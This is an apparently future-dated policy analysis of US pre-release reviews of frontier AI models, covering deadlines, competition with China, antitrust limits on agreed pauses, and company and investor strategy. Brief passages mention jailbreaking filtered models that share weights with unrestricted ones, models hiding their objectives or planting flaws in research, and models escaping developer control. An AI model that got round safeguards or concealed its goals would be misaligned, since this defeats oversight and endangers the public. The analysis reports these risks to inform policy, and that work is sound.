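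The rush seems likely to have caused some of the harm, though probably less than the first estimate suggests. Reviewers may leave the hardest cases until last, and those drugs would have caused trouble under any timetable. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadline, and many of those were presumably hard cases too.

An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can refuse a drug or ask for more data, and the company can't sell it in the meantime. AI testers under the June order have no approval to withhold, so if they notice something strange on day 28 of the 30-day limit, they can only report a suspicion they haven't fully checked or keep quiet. The limit could also lead testers to choose quick tests over slow ones and miss dangers that appear only when a model works for weeks.

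A longer review window wouldn't necessarily make testing more thorough. Suppose developers submit six models every three months, spread evenly, to an agency with 30 testers. With 30-day reviews, the agency has two models at a time and can assign 15 people to each, or 450 person-days per model. With 90-day reviews, it has six models at a time and can assign only five people to each, which is again 450 person-days. The extra time helps with tests that can't be sped up and with repeated rounds of fixes, but only more staff would increase the total amount of work.

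The FDA can extend a deadline, usually by three months, when a company submits major new information late in a review. A release review could have a similar rule with a much shorter extension. If testers documented a serious fault near the end, they would get a few more days to check the repair. Otherwise, the original deadline would stand. In the earlier example, testers would get five extra days for the retest, during a delay that the repair had already made necessary.

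## Competition: who gains and who loses

A month's delay hurts a company with one product more than a company with five, which can keep selling the other four. Some critics of release reviews therefore expect them to protect the largest developers from smaller ones. Others expect them to help Chinese developers, who don't have to wait for a US government review. Supporters answer that a common standard lets companies be careful without losing customers to a less careful rival.

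### Do reviews protect the largest developers?

Part of the cost of a review is the same for every company. Suppose engineers' time, legal advice and secure handling of the model come to $5 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion a year and 10% for a start-up that earns $50 million. A start-up may also be living on its savings. If it spends $10 million a month and has $60 million left, waiting a month uses up a sixth of the time before its money runs out.

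Large developers also know more about the rules, because officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks on the August framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a benefit to large firms. That benefit may not last, since a newcomer that takes part in reviews should get the same details. The companies that saw a draft had a longer-lasting advantage, because they could object to definitions before officials settled them.

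Trusted partner status mainly benefits customers, such as the security companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing that compete with firms left out of it. Some partners, such as Glasswing members Google and Microsoft, also build their own models.

Defenders of reviews reply that the threshold exempts small developers, because a start-up whose model is poor at hacking has nothing to submit. Open-weight developers seem to be exempt however good their models are, because the leaked definition covers only closed models. They could gain customers while the leading developers wait for reviews to finish.

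This reply holds for most small developers, but not for a challenger that is about to catch up. The threshold is based on a model's ability, not its developer's revenue, so a challenger becomes subject to review just as it starts to threaten the leaders. The challenger also needs to know in advance where the threshold lies, but in late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

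Even for a challenger, though, the review costs little compared with building the model. If a competitive training run costs $1 billion, a $5 million review adds 0.5%. The exemption also doesn't help a small security company that fails to become a trusted partner. Current reviews therefore seem more likely to entrench favoured customers than favoured developers. That would change if the wait grew to several months, which a start-up with six months of savings might not survive.

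Suspicion of the large developers also comes from inside the administration. In September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said AI companies were seeking barriers "that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He wasn't criticising the administration's voluntary review, which would burden a newcomer much less than a licence would.

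Anthropic attracts most of this suspicion. When Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) later observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it is weaker evidence about what a given rule would do, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

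### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how a safety rule can shift business to large companies. It limits what companies may do with personal data, and violations can bring fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15%.

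Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17% on a standard index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. In a market of four equal companies, the index would rise by about 17% if one grew from 25% to 43% and the others shrank equally. Most of the increase came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, although the effect persisted among advertising suppliers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found more lasting damage to small companies in Google's app store. It estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut new arrivals by half.

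The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' data, including a student with one app. The June order's review covers a handful of companies and carries no fine, so AI developers are unlikely to see anything like the loss of a third of apps. The research on websites is more relevant because there the customers chose which suppliers to keep. They probably dropped small suppliers partly because they feared being blamed for a supplier's mistake.

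AI customers could behave in the same way. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one that a government laboratory has tested, even if the other was exempt because it can't hack. The start-up that made the exempt model would then lose the sale. Officials could reduce this risk by saying publicly that exemption is not a sign of poor quality. The GDPR's effects faded over time, which is a reason to measure any such shift over years, not just in the first months after August.

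### Losing ground to China

Trump cited America's lead over China when he called off the May signing. The argument is that reviews delay American developers but not Chinese ones, letting the Chinese catch up or take customers. This is a serious argument because the lead is short; Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* put Chinese laboratories "only months behind" American ones.

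If American developers have a six-month lead and every American release comes 30 days late, customers see a lead of about five months. That lead stays about the same with each new model, because every release moves back by the same 30 days. It would keep shrinking only if the wait also slowed research, for example by cutting the revenue that pays for it. The companies' own engineers can usually keep using the new model during the wait.

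A staggered release may also slow developers who are trying to catch up. Chinese developers get help from distillation, training one model on the answers of another. This requires querying the model, so keeping it from the public for a month also delays the copying. How much this helps depends on whether the approved customers share their access.

On OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models, customers used Chinese models for 61.2 trillion tokens in the week of 7 to 13 September and American models for 21.8 trillion. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that Chinese models had led for twenty weeks in a row. Their lead therefore began in the week of 27 April, more than six weeks before Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, so the suspension can't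 have started it, though it may have widened it.

American models were also gaining users. The whole platform handled only 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The September total for American models alone was four times that. Customers seem to have given much of their new work to Chinese models without taking existing work away from American ones.

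Most of that new work comes from AI agents, which sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens by November, up from 19% a year earlier. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task, so a low price matters a lot. Price probably explains the Chinese lead better than release reviews do, especially since Yicai described the Chinese models as less capable. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch models, unlike a bank that buys Claude through a cloud company under a yearly contract.

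The suspension of Fable 5 is a poor test of whether customers switch to Chinese models. The model had been public for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. As Kahn noted, Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Customers could also switch to OpenAI, which would have hurt Anthropic but not the United States. A better test would be to take the companies that used Fable 5 before 12 June and check which models they were using in July.

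The China argument is stronger against sudden access rules than against reviews. A British hospital can plan around a 30-day delay to a model's release, but not around losing access on a Friday night. If it fears another cutoff, it has good reason to choose an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called it "cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from America's best models.

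Investors may have drawn a similar lesson. Kahn reported that Gary Marcus thought the suspension would make them doubt whether American AI companies were safe investments. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public that month, and its shares were trading by the end of November, but the suspension may still have reduced what investors were willing to pay.

### Why two careful companies might both refuse a review

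By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

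Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers from earlier, each have a new model and must decide whether to submit it for review. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each company, with Alder's first.

| | Birch submits | Birch refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder submits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder refuses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to submit to a voluntary government review. If both submit, they wait equally long and both benefit from safer products. If only one refuses, it releases first and takes some of the other's customers. If Birch submits, Alder's payoff is 4 for refusing and 3 for submitting. If Birch refuses, Alder's payoff is 2 for refusing and 1 for submitting. Alder is better off refusing either way, and so is Birch. Both therefore refuse and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both submitted.

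Now suppose that refusing costs a company 2, perhaps because large customers stop buying from it.

| | Birch submits | Birch refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder submits** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alder refuses** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Birch submits, Alder now gets 3 by submitting and 2 by refusing. If Birch refuses, Alder gets 1 by submitting and 0 by refusing. Submitting is therefore better for Alder whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both submit and get 3, so neither pays the cost of refusing. A common standard of this kind frees companies to be careful, even if they care only about their own results.

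A company never gains more than 1 by refusing, so any certain cost above 1 would be enough to deter it. If others might not notice the refusal, the cost has to be larger. For example, a cost of 2 is enough only if the chance of being noticed is above one half. The American review is weak here because officials know who takes part, but customers and insurers can't avoid a company for refusing if they never learn that it refused. Publishing the participants' names would strengthen the standard without revealing anything about the tests.

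The companies also face this choice again with every new model. Birch could submit for as long as Alder does and stop for good once Alder refuses. By refusing, Alder would gain 1 now and lose 1 in every later round, which would leave it worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above 50%. But an executive who believes the next model will decide the whole race has little reason to care about later rounds, so cooperation that depends on them is least reliable when the stakes seem highest.

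Amodei thinks careful companies have more power over their rivals than this game allows. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", recruits and customers reward responsible companies, and competitors then copy them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game, a reward above 1 for submitting would work as well as a penalty for refusing.

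His evidence is anecdotal, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Still, OpenAI shelved a major model in September, and Anthropic has since paused some of its work. Neither waited for a binding promise from the other. Companies that already have strong products may lose less by going first than the game suggests.

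### A company outside the standard

A third developer, Elm, is based abroad and ignores the standard. Suppose it takes customers worth 1 from each company that submits its model and waits, and none from a company that releases at once. Alder and Birch now get 2 each when both submit. A company that refuses alone also gets 2 after the cost of 2, so the standard no longer gives either company a reason to submit.

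Raising the loss from refusing to 3 would bring them back, but they would get only 2 each, the same as when nobody submitted and no standard existed. If Elm took more than 1 from each, both companies would be worse off under the standard and would probably lobby against it. If Elm took only 0.5, they would get 2.5 each and have a reason to support it. The public could gain in all these cases, but a voluntary standard won't last long if it leaves its members worse off.

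The harm Elm can do depends on how easily its model can replace theirs. Chinese models are already good replacements for American ones in cheap, routine agent work. They are weaker replacements for the most capable American models, which are the ones the June order covers. The Chinese lead on OpenRouter is weak evidence of how many customers would leave during a review of a covered frontier model. The risk of losing customers will grow if Chinese models catch up with the most capable American ones.

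Officials could bring American open-weight developers into the August framework by changing a definition, but bringing in Chinese developers would take diplomacy. In the final step of the plan Amodei published in September, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, which he admits would be hard to verify. The White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't require companies in either country to delay releasing models.

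### Why an agreed delay may be illegal

Alder and Birch could escape their problem by promising each other to wait, but American antitrust law makes that legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, an approach called the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a classic example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks much like one.

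Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers can't promise leniency and would have to warn of years in court.

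The risk depends on how much the companies decide together:

| Arrangement | What ties the companies together | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Nothing | Low |
| Each company submits to a government review separately | Nothing, if each sets its own release date | Low |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, whose findings can pause them all | One company's failed test stops the others | Medium |
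| The companies sign an agreement to pause | Promises, checks and penalties | High |

Felstead's analysis covers all of these except the government review, which should be legally safe for the same reason as a delay by one company. His assessment creates a problem for supporters of a coordinated pause, because the promises, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible also give a plaintiff proof that an agreement existed.

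On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI was by then known). They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

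The plaintiffs will probably struggle to show exactly what the companies agreed to. Executives who publicly support slower progress haven't necessarily promised each other to delay anything, and several weeks of talks could have been about safety tests. But the plaintiffs want triple damages, so even a weak case may make companies more cautious about talking to one another. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). By that standard, Anthropic's later decision to postpone its own training run is lawful.

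Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration criticised as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks.

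Most antitrust experts consulted in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One, quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. A letter would help, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit.

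Companies can do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. An essay in Lawfare recommends that they develop safety tests together and attack each other's models to find faults. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for such cooperation than the debate over a waiver suggests. Some of this work wouldn't require anyone to hold back a product. Developers could agree on a common test and each decide alone what to do about the results. They could probably also warn each other about attempts to distil their models, which, according to Just Security, they aren't working together to stop.

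A voluntary review gives companies less protection from antitrust claims than a compulsory one. If Congress required every developer to wait 30 days, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy, but a request from officials doesn't offer the same defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse an agreement to raise prices by showing that federal officials had known of it and gone along with it. That ruling poses little risk to a developer that accepts a review on its own. But if officials met with several developers together and all of them agreed on a release date, the companies could be sued, and the June order's clause against compulsory licensing would make it harder for them to argue that they had no choice.

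## Long-term strategy: what companies plan differently

If Alder, the hypothetical developer that delayed a model for three weeks because an official asked, returns to its old schedule for the next model, the request affected only one release. Alder has changed its long-term plans if it sets aside a month for government testing of every future model, hires people to handle the tests and keeps them on after the official leaves.

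To tell a new plan from a reaction, a researcher should look at what a company does when nobody is pressing it. Budgets, staff moves and product designs are good evidence because companies lose money by reversing them. Timing also helps to identify the cause, since a change that began before June 2026 can't be a response to the June order, even if it is consistent with the order.

Even formal statements are weaker evidence. On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the form a company files before it first sells shares to the public. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but wouldn't slow its development unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks on its own. That delay is small compared with the slowdown Amodei wants, so Mowshowitz wasn't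 far off, but the filing was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do even a month or so later.

### One model, two products

The clearest change is in how developers sell a model that is good at hacking. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but in June it sold one underlying model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September.

Selling two versions of a model should cost a company less than withholding it. Suppose the model would earn $10 million a day if everyone could use it. Withholding it for 60 days would cost $600 million in sales. If the company instead released a filtered version at once and the filters drove away 5% of sales, it would lose $30 million over the same period. It would also have to pay for the filters and for staff to vet customers, but withholding the model would be cheaper only if those expenses exceeded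 $570 million.

The filters are also the weak point. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, so a customer who got past every filter on Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thought that probably no model could ever resist every attack. UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that someone may still find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

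Selling a restricted version also carries a political risk, because the company has to explain why the public can't have it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. Lutnick's export letter in June covered both versions, including Fable 5 despite its filters.

Government pressure probably didn't start this practice. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview eight weeks before the June order, and it could hardly have designed Fable 5's safeguards in the week between the order and the launch. But it had been working with officials since about late April, while they were developing the order, so the officials' concerns may have influenced the details.

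The practice will probably last, because two competing companies have adopted it and it lets them earn money from models they would otherwise hold back. It is less likely to spread to developers of open-weight models, because users can run those models without the filters.

### Preparing for the reviewers

A developer that expects government testers at every launch has good reason to finish its safeguards early and keep records that outsiders can check. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. After the suspension, it announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

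The doubling is weaker evidence of a new plan than it seems. Anthropic gave no starting number, so it could mean 20 people or 400. A company that reassigns staff a month before launch also seems to be catching up rather than starting early. A safeguards team that started work when the training run did would be a much better sign. The suspension can't have caused the move, because the staff were reassigned before it happened.

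Anthropic has yet to do much of what it has announced about working with government testers. Besides lending them staff, it said it would set up teams for research that officials consider a priority and show officials its reports on hackers before publishing them. OpenAI has already sent experts to Washington, but this is publicly documented for only one model, GPT-5.6. Either company would show a lasting change if it kept such a team through several launches, including some that don't worry officials.

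They probably will, because delays are expensive. By the earlier estimate, a large developer might lose $6.8 million in sales for each day of delay. Twenty engineers at a generous $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, so they would cover their cost by saving about three days a year, such as one day on each of three launches.

Closer work with testers could make the tests less independent, though, especially since CAISI has little money and Anthropic has offered computing power. An agency that runs its tests on a developer's computers, with the developer's engineers explaining the results, may find it harder to conclude that the model isn't ready. Officials could reduce this problem by pooling computing power from several companies, so that testers don't depend on the company whose model they are examining.

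### Strong models that stay inside the company

The June order requires review before release, so a company can postpone the review by keeping a model for its own staff. Companies have the most reason to do this when the model speeds up their research. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including research on safety. Mowshowitz interpreted the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

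Outsiders can't measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones, because developers seldom disclose when their staff began using a model, but launch dates give a minimum. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the public got a filtered model of similar underlying ability 63 days later. GPT-5.6 reached its first partners 13 days before it reached the public. Employees tested both models before any customer had them, so the full gaps were longer.

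A short delay before release can matter a lot to a company that builds models quickly. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days and releases each one 60 days after its staff start using it. The staff then have a better model than the public half the time. If a review adds 30 days, they have a better model three-quarters of the time, and if the total wait reaches 120 days, they always have one.

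Anthropic's November pause on general releases could widen the gap between internal and public access, because it has no end date and the company's researchers wait only 14 days before using a new model to build later ones. If the pause delayed a finished model by 100 days, they could use it 86 days before the public. Anthropic said it paused releases because of the state of its filters, not the government's review, so this isn't an example of a company hiding a model from testers.

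No developer is publicly known to have kept a model in internal use for longer to avoid reviews. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about four months, which suggests that it does not prefer to keep its best models internal. The practice is therefore still a prediction. It would become more plausible if reviews grew longer or if internal models became so useful for research that sales mattered less.

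The danger doesn't depend on the motive. Anthropic warned investors that misbehaving models could undermine its research or plant flaws in its systems and in the training of later models. It also warned that it may become worse at measuring whether its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. Outside testers might catch these problems, but only if they see the model before staff depend on it.

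Few rules cover companies' internal use of their models. California requires large developers to address it in their published safety frameworks, and the companies that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down models used internally. Neither limits how long staff may use a model that no outsider has tested. Lutnick's export letter in June restricted internal use, but only by nationality. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

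### What the companies tell investors

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents on 1 June, the day before Trump signed the June order and eleven days before Fable 5 was suspended. When it published the documents in October, it listed government action among the main risks to its business. The list included new export controls, the Pentagon's supply chain label, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for testing models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Anthropic also warned that officials might enforce rules against it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and visa decisions for its staff.

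The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share offering. But the length shows little about strategy. Investors may sue over an omitted risk if the share price falls, so a company's lawyers have good reason to mention every danger they can think of. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) similarly says that companies routinely warn about policy changes, particularly if they sell to governments.

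Anthropic told investors that it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June and that similar government action could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) noted that the company also expected that future rules might require technical controls on access or limit where it could offer its models. So the company now treats a repeat of June as an ordinary business risk.

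Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its public positions had drawn criticism from powerful politicians, but said it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking about AI policy. If government pressure was meant to silence the company, this is evidence that it failed. The filing doesn't show whether the pressure made Anthropic more careful about releases, because a risk factor describes a danger rather than how managers will respond to it.

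Investors seem to have been less alarmed than some forecasters. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated in June that the suspension cut the chance of Anthropic selling shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected regulators to take longer over a filing that had to explain how the government could switch off the company's top product. Anthropic's shares were trading by the end of November, so there was no long delay. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since FutureSearch still thought a sale by May was likely.

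Another forecast that did badly came from the technology analyst David Linthicum, who predicted on 16 June that Anthropic and the administration would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). The controls stayed in place for another two weeks, and in October Anthropic still said a repeat could happen. Linthicum also thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model, but OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview ten days later.

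OpenAI's plans for a share sale are weaker evidence of the effect of reviews. It filed confidentially on 8 June and hoped to sell shares in the fourth quarter, but by late June it was leaning towards 2027. The Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models* suggests that the government's slow approval of GPT-5.6 customers gave the company one more reason to wait. However, OpenAI's advisers reportedly cited unsettled markets and the sharp swings in SpaceX's shares after its own sale, which are enough to explain the delay without the review.

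Going public may change how companies handle government requests. A listed American company has to report material changes in its risks in its quarterly filings. If officials asked Anthropic to hold back a major model for two months, its lawyers might conclude that it had to tell shareholders. Outsiders could then learn about some reviews that the August framework keeps secret.

### Asking Congress for a law

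Both companies want Congress to replace case-by-case requests with a law. On the night it lost access to Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had already publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals it has promoted since June, would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

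In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked to Politico. Under the draft, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

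By early December lawmakers had three other serious proposals, none of them law:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How officials could stop one | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators who need no licence | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | A new regulator in Commerce could block it | Stronger state laws survive |
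| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block it | Stronger state laws survive |

The court requirement attracted the most criticism. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would not also have to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

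Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved after the June suspension, because a judge would have asked Lutnick for his evidence. But courts can be slow, and Anthropic waited 27 days for the first ruling against the Pentagon's label. If a judge took that long over a model that really could help someone attack a power grid, the attacker would have almost a month to use it. Congress could avoid this by letting officials suspend a model for a few days while a judge examines the case.

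The draft might not have prevented the June suspension, because Lutnick used export controls. Unless a new law also limited export controls, a later Commerce Secretary could ignore the court procedure and send another letter.

Under the draft, companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. This weakness also showed up among Gujarat's pollution auditors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Commerce couldn't correct this later, because the draft would bar it from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

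Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates research, where he thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite it. That concession doesn't cover the court procedure or the evaluators, which are left for later proposals.

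Critics accuse Anthropic of writing rules for its own benefit, but they disagree about how. Kahn reported that David Sacks accused it of "regulatory capture", using fear to obtain rules that would keep competitors out. Hashim thinks the leaked draft is too weak because the company is protecting itself from a hostile administration. The draft fits Hashim's account better. Rules with cheap audits and a high bar for blocking a model wouldn't keep many competitors out, and the spending threshold in Anthropic's earlier proposals would exempt most start-ups.

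On 10 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wanted compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-release evaluations. Five days later, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lehane endorsed an earlier version of the bill, so his support doesn't automatically extend to the revised one.

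The money behind OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC, a political fund with no limit on what it can raise and spend, that works to override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Supporting one federal law while opposing many state laws is consistent, and becomes suspect only if the federal law never arrives, because the companies would then be subject to neither. OpenAI was also enlarging its policy team in September (Curi (2026), *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*), which is better evidence of a long campaign than any single endorsement.

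In mid-September Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Within two weeks the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was consistent with that statement. The model's poor test results are enough to explain the decision, so a better test of whether OpenAI's strategy has changed would be how it handles the next model that narrowly passes. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

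Companies' responses to the newer bills would show how much regulation they really want. MONITOR would effectively require a licence, which Hashim and colleagues consider a formal version of what the administration already does. Under SAFE, CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. These powers would interfere directly with Anthropic's plan to have AI build better AI. But Amodei has called for a compulsory wait before companies use new models in such research, so Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose such restrictions outright.

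Even if Congress passed SAFE quickly, companies would need a plan for the 18 months before most of its measures started. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the pace OpenAI kept from July to November, it would release about eight more major models in those 18 months.

### Customers who keep a second supplier

A business that builds its work around one model can lose access to it because of a dispute it has no part in. The most visible reaction has come from the Pentagon, which announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". The Pentagon had tried to drive Anthropic out of military work, so the move was partly meant to remove the company. Using several suppliers would still protect the department in a dispute with any one of them, including one it now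 has good relations with.

There is less evidence about ordinary businesses. More than a hundred customers told Anthropic they were worried about the Pentagon dispute, but that doesn't mean they cancelled their contracts. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such protection could include a refund if the government suspends a model, or guaranteed access to an older one. The number of customers who have obtained such terms isn't publicly known.

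Whether a second supplier is worth paying for depends mostly on how good a customer's existing fallback is. If a hospital group would lose $50,000 a day without its model, a 19-day suspension like the one Fable 5's users experienced would cost it $950,000. A standby contract that costs $100,000 a year and prevents the whole loss would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a suspension is above about 11%. But if an older model from the same company can do most of the work, the loss might be only $5,000 a day, or $95,000 in total, which is less than one year of the standby contract. Since Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed available in June, many customers could reasonably have decided against a second supplier.

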